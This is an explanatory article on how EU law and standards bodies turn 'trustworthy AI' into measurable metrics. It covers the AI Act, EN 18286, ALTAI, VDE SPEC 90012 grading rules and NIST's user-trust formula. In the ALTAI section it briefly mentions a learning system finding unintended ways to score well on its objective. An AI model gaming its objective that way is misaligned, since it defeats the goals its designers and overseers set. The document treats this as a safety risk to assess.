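# Trust metrics for AI in standards bodies and European regulation

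## What a trust metric is and how a standard gains legal force in Europe

A trust metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a number used to represent one aspect of an AI system's trustworthiness, such as its share of correct answers on a test or the difference in its error rates between two groups of people. Since 2019 the European Union (EU) has tried to turn "trustworthy AI" from a list of ethical principles into something companies can demonstrate and authorities can check. The central law is the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended two years later through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Its most detailed requirements are for high-risk AI systems, which are either systems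 for certain listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, or systems in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Much of the technical detail comes from standards, which are documents that private committees write and companies can choose to follow or ignore.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, the Act's term for an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The legal text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but doesn't give a number. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metric behind it, in the instructions for use. The Commission, the EU's executive, must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to the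 Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The duty to achieve that level applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

So the company will have to print a figure in its manual, say 91%. Article 15 does not settle what that figure should measure or whether 91% is enough. The company, a standards committee, an authority or, in the end, a court has to decide. The figure results from a series of steps that began with a principle, and at each step people chose what to measure and what to leave out. The question for the whole European project is how much of the principle each step preserves, and how far the resulting number is evidence that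 a system is safe.

### Trust, trustworthiness and what can be counted

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify this reliance, including those of the people and organisations behind the system. A person's trust may not match a system's trustworthiness. One recruiter may trust software that produces poor rankings because its interface is polished, while another may distrust software that works well out of habit. A survey of recruiters would measure their trust but not the quality of the rankings.

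Philosophers often also distinguish trust from mere reliance. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues follow the philosopher Annette Baier: we are disappointed when something we rely on fails, but we may feel betrayed when someone we trust fails us, because trust carries moral expectations. Software has no will and owes nobody an explanation, so they prefer to speak of reliance on AI systems and to keep trust for the designers, developers and deployers, who can answer for what they did. This is a fair objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI", but it undermines regulation less than it might seem to, because an authority that checks the ranking software needs evidence about the system and the company, not a measure of anybody's trust.

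Tropmann-Frick and colleagues report that computer scientists have fairly well-established measures for fairness, explainability, privacy and robustness, but no ready technical metric for trustworthiness as a whole. The available measures also conflict with one another. Increasing robustness can reduce accuracy, and treating groups equally can worsen the treatment of similar individuals. Choosing a metric therefore involves choosing a trade-off, even if no one discusses it as one.

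Three more terms describe how people measure a property and judge the result. An indicator is something people observe in place of a property they cannot observe directly. A metric is an indicator expressed as a number by a stated procedure. A threshold is the value of the metric at which a system counts as acceptable. In the hiring case, the property is the software's ability to pick out suitable candidates, which nobody can observe when it ranks them. One possible indicator is agreement with experienced recruiters. The metric might be the share of 1,000 old applications on which the software and the recruiters reached the same verdict. If the threshold were 90%, the company's 91% would pass.

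Whether a pass is meaningful depends on the metric's construct validity, the degree to which it captures the property it is named after. Suppose a town judged how well people drive by their marks in the written theory test. The marking would be consistent between examiners, but a person could get full marks without ever having driven. The test measures knowledge of the rules of the road well, but driving ability poorly. The recruiter example has the same problem. If the recruiters favoured graduates of a few universities, 91% agreement mostly shows how closely the software repeats that habit. A stricter threshold would make this worse, because a system with 99% agreement would repeat the habit even more closely. Plain accuracy can also mislead, since a detector that calls every mole harmless scores well simply because melanoma is rare.

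Even a valid metric needs a procedure that others can repeat. This is difficult for AI systems because, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing random seeds and software versions, but then they are often no longer testing the system as customers use it. Bisconti and Galisai propose that the measured property should stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, even if the outputs are not identical, and that laboratories should report the spread they find. On this view, a score of 91% is incomplete without the test conditions and a margin, such as two points either way.

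JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, works mainly on horizontal standards, which are meant for all sectors and uses. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards cannot set meaningful performance thresholds, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want horizontal standards to specify methods and forms of evidence, and separate profiles for each sector to set the thresholds. This division is sensible, but it only works where somebody writes the profile. Without one for recruitment, the hiring company would have a common method for calculating its 91% but would still choose its own pass mark.

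### From legal requirement to cited standard

The AI Act borrows its method from European product safety law. Since 1985, under the "New Approach", EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The enquiry draft of the first AI Act standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), says an essential requirement sets out "results to be attained" or hazards to deal with, but not the technical solution. Article 15 of the AI Act fits this definition. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the requirements for high-risk systems as deliberately abstract and says this makes them hard for companies to implement. A fixed accuracy figure in the statute would have been easier to apply, but the same figure would have applied to ranking job applicants and to border checks, and changing it would have taken a new law.

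Once the law is in place, the Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act these are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. The request identifies which legal provisions need a supporting standard and sets target dates. The Commission issued its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was law, and an amended one in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for standards, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

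JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021, then drafts the standard. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work in groups and aim for consensus. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a draft reads "the provider shall report the error rate for each group", a company that wants to claim conformity has to report that figure. If "shall" is changed to "should", reporting it is only recommended. Commission officials attend as observers. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, opened in September 2025, the European Commission counted seven of them, who explain the law and review drafts but neither write the text nor vote.

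A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where any interested party can comment through the national bodies, and then to a formal vote of the members. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, which were running late, allowed AI drafts to skip the formal vote and be published after a positive enquiry vote, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. EN 18286 on quality management, the first standard to complete the process, went through both stages. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to a later entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

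Next the Commission assesses the text. It hires outside consultants for many standards, but for AI it chose to rely on its own AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. The assessors use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law and should not reinterpret it. It should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and suited to showing compliance objectively. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. This criterion fits poorly with a standard on quality management, which is entirely about the company's organisation.

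The Commission told the Ombudsman that it makes sure a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's essential requirements, but that it has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that. If a committee agreed on a pass mark of 90% for accuracy, the Commission could accept or refuse the standard, but it could not change the figure to 95%. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, though at the time of the reply it had no plan to.

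If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text has legal effect as a harmonised standard only after this citation. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the system must show that it breaches the law. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to the citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

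The standard is still voluntary. The hiring company may ignore it entirely and prove in its own way that its system complies with the law. But it would then have to defend its approach "line by line", as Bisconti and Galisai put it, to assessors who have nothing comparable to judge it against. Most companies will presumably prefer to follow the standard, so a metric in a voluntary document can end up working much like a rule.

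### Annex ZA

Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Annex ZA, a table at the back of the standard, links the standard's clauses to the articles of the law that they aim to cover. A reader who wants to know what a company gains by following the standard has to start there, even though the draft of EN 18286 labels the annex "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements.

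Suppose that Annex ZA of an accuracy standard links a clause on reporting formats to paragraph 3 of Article 15, the duty to declare accuracy levels, but links nothing to paragraph 1, the duty to reach an appropriate level. If the hiring company follows that clause, authorities must presume that it has declared its 91% accuracy correctly, but they need not presume that 91% is high enough. Bisconti and Galisai want the table to be traceable clause by clause because a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

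EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on the provider's quality management system. It covers governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything". That may be nearly true for a compliance department, but the standard changes much less for accuracy. The enquiry draft defined "quality objectives" as measurable goals, but the provider sets them. A company can have a well-run process for choosing and checking these goals and still choose poor ones.

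### How a metric gets into a standard

The simplest way to propose a metric for a European standard is through a national committee. An expert applies to their country's standards body, joins its delegation, and proposes the metric in a JTC 21 working group or in a comment during the enquiry. The participants then decide by consensus whether to keep it.

The Commission's request has an earlier and broader effect. By listing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as subjects, it determined which properties the committee would have to make checkable, though it sets no pass mark for the ranking software. Any property missing from the list needs backing from someone else.

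European standards also draw on texts from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it whole. One of the accuracy documents on JTC 21's list in late 2024, prEN ISO/IEC 23282, was such an adoption. Standards can also borrow smaller parts, as the draft of EN 18286 did when it took its definition of "measurement" from ISO/IEC rules. However, international standards are not accepted automatically. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a standard for AI management systems, and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because it used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and had a different overall aim. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, with an annex showing how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

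Liaison organisations, which represent interests that national delegations may miss, also take part. The EU part-funds four of them, for small businesses, consumers, the environment and trade unions. The consumer body, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the small-business body leads the working group that drafted it.

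Publicly funded research is the least visible route. A project's work plan may include a standardisation task, in which researchers bring a test method or a measure to a committee, usually by joining a national delegation. Public money also pays individual experts directly. StandICT.eu, a European programme for standards work in information technology, has given over €7 million to more than 900 of them, by the Commission's count. In StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), one fellow described contributing to the working draft of a standard on the trustworthiness of AI systems. JTC 21 circulated the draft to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December. Under a second StandICT grant, the fellow promised to see that the experts' comments were "processed duly". This gave the same funded person two chances to affect the draft,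 first by helping to write it and then by helping to handle the comments. Nothing suggests that this was improper, and committees depend on people with the time to do such work. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the programme's entry for EN 18286, lists another fellow, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor.

That post names no metric. According to StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*, the planned framework was to supply terms, general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular uses, and refer readers to other standards for accuracy and robustness. Tracing a particular number to the person who proposed it is even harder, because CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents outside the participating bodies, and their internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Campaigners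 have challenged this secrecy, pointing to court rulings that treat cited standards as part of EU law. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the matter with the Commission on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

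## 2018 to 2022: from ethical principles to checklists and scores

Many of the properties that JTC 21 is trying to make checkable go back to a list older than the AI Act. In June 2018 the Commission set up an independent group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write ethical guidelines. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April that year. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where robustness covers a system's social environment as well as its technology. The group left lawfulness mostly to existing law and concentrated on ethics and robustness.

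It started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. From these it developed seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make their own decisions and step in when necessary
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack and plans for failure
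- privacy and data governance, which covers the quality of the data as well as access to it
- transparency about the data, the system's decisions and its limits
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- societal and environmental well-being, from energy use to effects on jobs and democracy
- accountability, including audits and redress for people the system harms

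These requirements outlived the group. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, counts its work among the influences on the AI Act.

As early as its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI expected an ethical approach to "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". But the group's seven requirements mostly describe systems and the organisations behind them. The group hoped people would trust a system once it was trustworthy, and offered no way to check whether they did.

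The group also discussed "red lines" but dropped them. These were uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that industry representatives had pushed the red lines out. Without them, the requirements describe how to build a system well but rarely rule out building it. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and found that organisations also use such texts for communication and influence, which fits Metzinger's complaint.

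### ALTAI and its questions

The guidelines included a trial list of questions for developers. The Commission piloted it from June to December 2019 through two public questionnaires and fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The High-Level Expert Group on AI then revised the list and published it on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. ALTAI is a self-assessment in which a team of developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff answers questions about its own system under each of the seven requirements.

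One of ALTAI's questions on fairness is "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" Another is whether the team ensured "a quantitative analysis or metrics to measure and test" its chosen definition. Suppose the hiring company from the previous section defines fairness as shortlisting men and women at the same rate, then tests the software and finds that it shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women. The company can truthfully answer yes to both questions, just as it could if the rates were 20% and 19%. ALTAI prescribes no fairness metric or threshold, and nobody outside the company has to see the result.

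Some questions call for more than a yes or no, such as how long the provider will supply security updates. Some of the yes-or-no questions are also demanding. One asks whether the team considered that a system that keeps learning in use might find "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". This is a safety problem because a system can score highly in a way its designers never wanted. In a footnote on accuracy, the group also advises developers to look at false positives and false negatives, since accuracy alone may not reflect how well a system performs.

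The group designed ALTAI to encourage "thoughtful reflection", not to serve as a metric. It let organisations add or leave out questions, and stated that it could not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI met the requirements. A completed list is weak evidence about the software, since at best it shows that a company discussed the right subjects. And because companies can choose their own questions, a buyer cannot compare different vendors' answers.

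### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), published by the AI Ethics Impact Group three months before ALTAI appeared, proposed a way to grade AI systems. VDE, an association for electrical engineering and information technology, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the project, and most of the researchers were German. Their starting point was that well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines already existed. Nearly all contained the same values, but oversight bodies had no way to check whether anyone followed them.

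The group responded with the VCIO model, which has four levels. A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines what would fulfil or violate the value. An indicator is a sign that the criterion is met, and an observable is what an assessor finds when looking for that sign. One criterion for transparency is disclosure of where the data came from. An indicator is whether the developer documented this, and the observables range from complete logs with version control to no documentation.

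The AI Ethics Impact Group concluded that logic alone does not lead from one level down to the next, so people have to make and defend a normative choice at every level, including the choice of observables, which can look purely technical. The group illustrates this with a lake. Everyone agrees that its water should be of good quality, but people who drink the water and people who fish in it mean different things by "quality". The phosphate level is an indicator for both. A low level suits the drinkers better than the fish, so the same reading is good under one criterion and bad under the other, and a better phosphate meter would not settle the dispute.

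The group proposed printing the results on a label like the energy label on fridges. It would cover six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. According to the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart, each value would get its own grade from A to G. The Bertelsmann Stiftung stresses that the label would not be a yes/no seal. Buyers could then choose based on the values that matter most to them, such as privacy or reliability.

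The grades would not depend on how someone uses the system. The group covered use in a separate risk matrix with two axes, the intensity of the potential harm and how far the affected person depends on the decision. The matrix produces five classes, from class 0, where ethics needs no special attention, to class 4, where nobody should use an algorithmic decision system. Class 4 brings back a kind of red line. Regulators could demand minimum grades for the riskier classes, so the scheme separates measurement from thresholds, much as Bisconti and Galisai later suggested for standards.

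### Grading reliability under VDE SPEC 90012

Two years later VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum started the project, and the experts came from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd, and several universities and institutes. VDE's procedure does not require all interested parties to take part, and VDE published no draft for comment. Sebastian Hallensleben, who also chaired JTC 21, led the project. In an interview with VDE (2022), he again cited energy labels as the example to follow.

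Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, set out the full scheme. It has five values, because environmental sustainability lost its own grade and became one of three criteria under fairness. Reliability is the simplest value to follow from top to bottom. It has two criteria, one for design, with eight indicators, and one for operation, with two. The indicators for operation concern how the provider monitors the system when conditions change and how the system copes with failure:

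| Grade | Score | Monitoring when conditions change | Coping with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Continuous monitoring and testing across the whole area of use | Redundancy, fallback, alerts, fail-safe logging, secure failure, system restoration |
| B | 1 | Continuous, in key areas | As for A, but without system restoration |
| C | 2 | Regular, in key areas | Redundancy, fallback, alerts, secure failure |
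| D | 3 | Occasional, with integrity checks | Fallback, alerts, secure failure |
| E | 4 | Occasional, without integrity checks | Fallback, alerts |
| F | 5 | Occasional testing only | Fallback, basic alerts |
| G | 6 | None | None |

The assessor grades each indicator and converts the grades into scores. The average score, rounded to a whole number, gives the grade for the criterion. Halves round up, towards the worse grade. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way, with equal weights, to get the grade for the value.

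Hauschke and Hildebrandt allow some exceptions. A criterion gets a G if it has a G on a "negative anchor" indicator (a necessary condition), and an A if it has an A on a "positive anchor" (a sufficient condition). Assessors can skip certain indicators that do not apply, such as privacy questions for a system that uses no personal data, and then divide by a smaller number. If a system contains several models or datasets that earn different grades on an indicator, the worst grade counts.

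Suppose the hiring company monitors its ranking software continuously and everywhere, which earns an A, but has no fallback and no alerts for when the software fails, which earns a G. If both are ordinary indicators, their scores of 0 and 6 average 3, so operation gets a D. If the eight answers on design average 1, a B, then the average for design and operation together is 2, and the label would show a C for reliability.

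Other rules give other grades for the same answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Grade for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria count equally (the VDE rule) | (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 | C |
| All ten indicators count equally | (8 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 1.4 | B |
| Operation counts three times as much as design | (1 + 3 × 3) / 4 = 2.5 | D |
| Coping with failure is a negative anchor | (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 | E |
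| The worst answer decides | 6 | G |

The company could therefore get anything from a B to a G without changing its code. Each rule suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to reward general diligence would average the answers, while someone worried about a breakdown in the middle of a hiring round would let the worst answer decide. A buyer who sees only the letter cannot tell who chose the rule.

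The averages also assume that the steps between grades are equal. Going from continuous monitoring everywhere to continuous monitoring in key areas lowers the score by one point, as does going from occasional testing to none. The letters rank the practices but don't show how much safer one is than the next, so the averages imply more precision than the assessor's observations support.

Averaging can hide a poor grade on one criterion. The three criteria for fairness are fairness during development, working and supply chain conditions, and ecologically sustainable development. A system with an E for the first and an A for each of the others would average 1.33, which ordinary rounding turns into a B. Software whose developers had done little to prevent unfair treatment would then get a good fairness grade, partly because of its ecological record. Each criterion is reasonable on its own, but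 the average no longer measures what a job applicant would understand by "fair".

In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group had been more cautious. It treated indicators as necessary conditions that "cannot be weighed against or substituted for each other", although it allowed the observed values behind them to compensate for one another or to have a "killer" effect. The negative anchors preserve some of this caution, but everywhere else a good answer can make up for a bad one.

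A more basic problem is construct validity. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define reliability as a system's ability to perform its intended function under given conditions for a specified time. By this definition, an assessor would want to know how often the ranking software fails, but both indicators for operation record precautions rather than failures. Precautions are useful, but a carefully monitored system may still fail every week. The specification also sets no minimum grades, leaving them to companies, users and authorities.

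VDE SPEC 90012 improved on a checklist because two assessors who disagree about a grade can identify the line in the table on which they differ. VDE still presents it among its tools for AI quality. According to Casadomo (2024), the engineers' association IEEE later used it as one basis for a joint specification for an AI trust label.

### What "verifiable" adds

ISO and IEC instead started by defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition appears in their 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, and again in their 2022 AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. They treat trust separately, as the confidence of a user or other stakeholder that a system will behave as intended.

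The word "verifiable" makes the definition stricter, because in ISO standards verification means confirming through objective evidence that something fulfils specified requirements. If the hiring company claims that its software treats applicants fairly, it has to define "fairly" as a stated requirement, such as a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women, and produce records that somebody else can check.

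Requiring trustworthiness to be verifiable also excludes a good deal. An applicant may expect the software to take an unusual career seriously, but no auditor can verify this unless someone translates the expectation into a requirement. A system could deserve people's trust without counting as trustworthy, because nobody has found a way to demonstrate it. This is probably right for an authority, which cannot act on qualities it has no evidence for. The danger is that committees start from what they can verify and then treat it as everything stakeholders expect.

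The definition also leaves open whose expectations count. Employers, who buy the software, may expect it to save time, while applicants expect it to read their applications properly. Verification doesn't resolve this difference, because it only establishes whether the system meets requirements somebody has already chosen. A system can pass even if those requirements were chosen badly. ISO distinguishes verification from validation, which checks whether a product suits its intended use.

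### Which requirements have metrics

If verification depends on measurable requirements, it matters how many of the seven requirements can be measured. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews metrics and criteria from the literature. Its search started with 971 papers, and its main findings are based on 63 publications.

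Fairness had by far the most developed metrics. Some compare groups, for instance by their error rates or rates of positive decisions. Others compare similar individuals, or test whether a decision would change if a person's sex or ethnicity were different. Newer ones examine combinations of attributes, such as sex and age. Researchers have also built measures for single uses, including several for loan approval. But McCormack and Bendechache found no established metrics for accessible design or for involving the people affected, both of which ALTAI places under fairness.

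Technical robustness and safety was also well researched. Researchers simulate attacks and count how many succeed, or rate each possible failure by its severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The most prominent privacy metric is epsilon, which comes from differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness so that outputs reveal little about any one person. A lower epsilon means more privacy but usually less accuracy. Other researchers measure how much training data a model leaks.

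The remaining requirements had far fewer metrics. Transparency had some lists of questions and a public index of how much companies disclose about their models, but few metrics. McCormack and Bendechache found few ways to quantify human oversight and very little research on a metric for accountability, which assessors mainly judge by checking whether documents and procedures exist. They knew of no metric for societal and environmental well-being.

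This ranking probably exaggerates the gaps somewhat. The search terms included "bias", "fairness" and "transparency", but not "privacy", "robustness", "safety" or "energy", so the search was more likely to find papers on fairness than on electricity use. Engineers can measure the energy a model consumes, and ALTAI mentions both energy and carbon emissions. The gap is more convincing for democracy, working life and accountability, which have no obvious unit of measurement.

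*Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), a companion review of 34 papers on evaluation methods, found a similar pattern. Automated tests mostly covered fairness, while assessors of the less researched requirements relied on questionnaires or untested frameworks. Even with the fairness tools, practitioners struggled to translate real concerns into numbers. Researchers studying age bias in job selection considered two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, impractical for real use because they needed so much human effort.

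So a requirement with many metrics is not necessarily under control. But the uneven supply of metrics matters for the law, because a committee under time pressure can borrow a fairness metric from the literature, whereas for accountability it would have to invent one or, more likely, ask for a document.

### Measuring trust in people

McCormack and Bendechache also found a measure that, like a survey of recruiters, assesses the users rather than the system. Researchers who make a system more explainable often test their success by asking users how much they trust its results, and users tend to report more trust when they get more explanation.

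Psychologists and engineers had been studying trust in machines long before the European guidelines. In a widely used questionnaire by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, published in 2000, respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7, for example that they are wary of it or can trust it. Such scales are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they measure what people report about themselves, which may differ from how they behave.

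Other researchers therefore observe reliance. They give people a task and a machine's advice, and count how often people follow it, including when it is wrong. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide people through a building and then staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half of them had just watched it navigate badly. A questionnaire might have missed this behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they trusted the robot. Some may have followed it because they had little time to think.

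John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little ignore it where it would help. On this view, evaluators can judge whether a trust score is good or bad only by comparing it with the system's measured performance.

The most ambitious attempt to put user trust into a formula came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2021 Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen published a draft report, NIST IR 8332, titled *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*. They treated trust as depending on a user *u*, a system *s* and a context *a*. In simplified form:

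Trust(*u*, *s*, *a*) = *f*(UTP(*u*), PST(*u*, *s*, *a*))

UTP, the "user trust potential", covers what people bring with them, such as personality, culture and earlier experience with technology. PST, the "perceived system trustworthiness", combines the user's experience of the system with its perceived technical trustworthiness. The technical part rests on nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. For each one, the user judges how much it matters in the context (pertinence, *p*) and whether the system has enough of it (sufficiency, *s*). The technical part is then the sum of the products:

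*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*₉*s*₉

The weights allow for context. Someone who wants music recommendations may not mind one wrong answer in ten, but the same error rate would matter a great deal in a cancer diagnosis.

Suppose a recruiter cares only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.7, and explainability, with a weight of 0.3, and rates their sufficiency at 0.9 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78. The company then adds fluent explanations that have little to do with how the software ranks people, and leaves the rankings unchanged. The recruiter is impressed and raises the explainability rating to 0.9, so the sum rises to 0.90.

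The main objection to the formula, as the example suggests, is that every term describes the user's perception, so a provider can raise the score by improving users' impression of the system without improving the system itself. Because the formula adds its terms, strong accuracy can also compensate for poor safety, much as in VDE's averages. And the people harmed by a bad decision are often not the users. A rejected job applicant may never have seen the software, and the score reflects only the recruiter's trust in it.

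NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of July 2021 but appears never to have issued a final version. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has become far more influential. The framework describes characteristics of trustworthy systems and contains no formula for user trust.

### Why Europe left people's trust out

European institutions took the same approach but did not propose a formula. ALTAI came closest to a trust metric. It includes questions on whether a system could lead users to rely on it too much and whether the provider regularly surveys users about their understanding of its decisions. In a footnote, the High-Level Expert Group on AI observes that users' confidence depends on how well their expectations fit the system's actual performance, an idea close to calibrated trust. But a provider can answer yes to both questions without measuring how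 much users rely on the system.

User trust is not among the five values in VDE SPEC 90012 or the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards. The AI Act addresses over-reliance in its rules on human oversight. Providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it automatically. The Act does not require providers to measure this tendency.

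There are good reasons for leaving trust scores out. A regulator that rewarded high scores would reward companies for persuading people, which they already do well. Scores also vary with the users, so the same software could pass in one country and fail in another. This would fit badly with product law, where the Commission wants reproducible tests and requirements that concern the product. Low trust may also be justified when a system is bad, so it would be odd to treat it as a defect to repair.

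These arguments count against making trust a target, but they are much weaker against measuring reliance. Suppose the ranking software assesses 1,000 applications and gets 90 wrong, which gives the 91% accuracy in the manual. If recruiters accept every verdict, the final decisions contain 90 errors. If they correct 60 of those errors but wrongly overrule 20 good verdicts, the final decisions contain 50. The software is identical in both cases, but an applicant is almost twice as likely to suffer an error in the first. When a law relies on human oversight as a safeguard, regulators should know which case applies, and they can't find out by testing the software alone.

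Such a test would be more expensive than a benchmark, and its result would hold only for similar users in similar conditions. But product regulation already includes tests of this kind. Manufacturers of medical devices test them with representative users under the usability standard IEC 62366-1, because a pump that works in the laboratory can still kill a patient if nurses misread its display. A provider of hiring software could similarly give recruiters a set of applications with known errors and report how many of the errors they caught.

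## 2021 to 2024: how the AI Act recast trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months after ALTAI appeared. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace its purpose to a 2020 White Paper, in which the Commission described a lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission hoped the law would remedy this. The proposal borrowed from the seven requirements of the High-Level Expert Group on AI but arranged its rules by risk. It would ban a few practices as unacceptably risky, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet detailed requirements, and companies would have to disclose chatbots and deepfakes. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate from the time of the proposal that 85% of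 AI systems would face no requirements.

The European Parliament tried to keep the seven requirements together. Its June 2023 version contained "general principles applicable to all AI systems", which it took directly from the group's list (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). After the EU institutions reached a deal that December, the principles appeared only in the preamble, where *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls them "non-binding" and encourages companies and standards bodies to take them into account.

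### Seven requirements and seven articles

The binding requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. These seven articles don't correspond one to one with the seven requirements of 2019.

| Requirement of 2019 | Result | Articles | What the articles cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Narrowed | 14 | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system; nothing separate on people's own agency |
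| Technical robustness and safety | Binding | 9, 15 | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Partly binding | 10 | Quality and management of data; privacy remains with data protection law |
| Transparency | Binding, but narrower | 11, 12, 13 | Technical documentation, automatic logs, and instructions for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) |
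| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Narrowed | 10 | Bias in data; inclusive design left to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Left to voluntary codes | None | Nothing |
| Accountability | Narrowed | 11, 12 | Records that an authority can inspect; no redress |

Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. Article 16 requires high-risk systems to be accessible to people with disabilities, Article 17 covers quality management, and Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions about them. Environmental sustainability and diverse development teams, however, are covered only by the voluntary codes of conduct in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*. These codes should rest on "clear objectives and key performance indicators", although McCormack and Bendechache knew of no metric for societal and environmental well-being.

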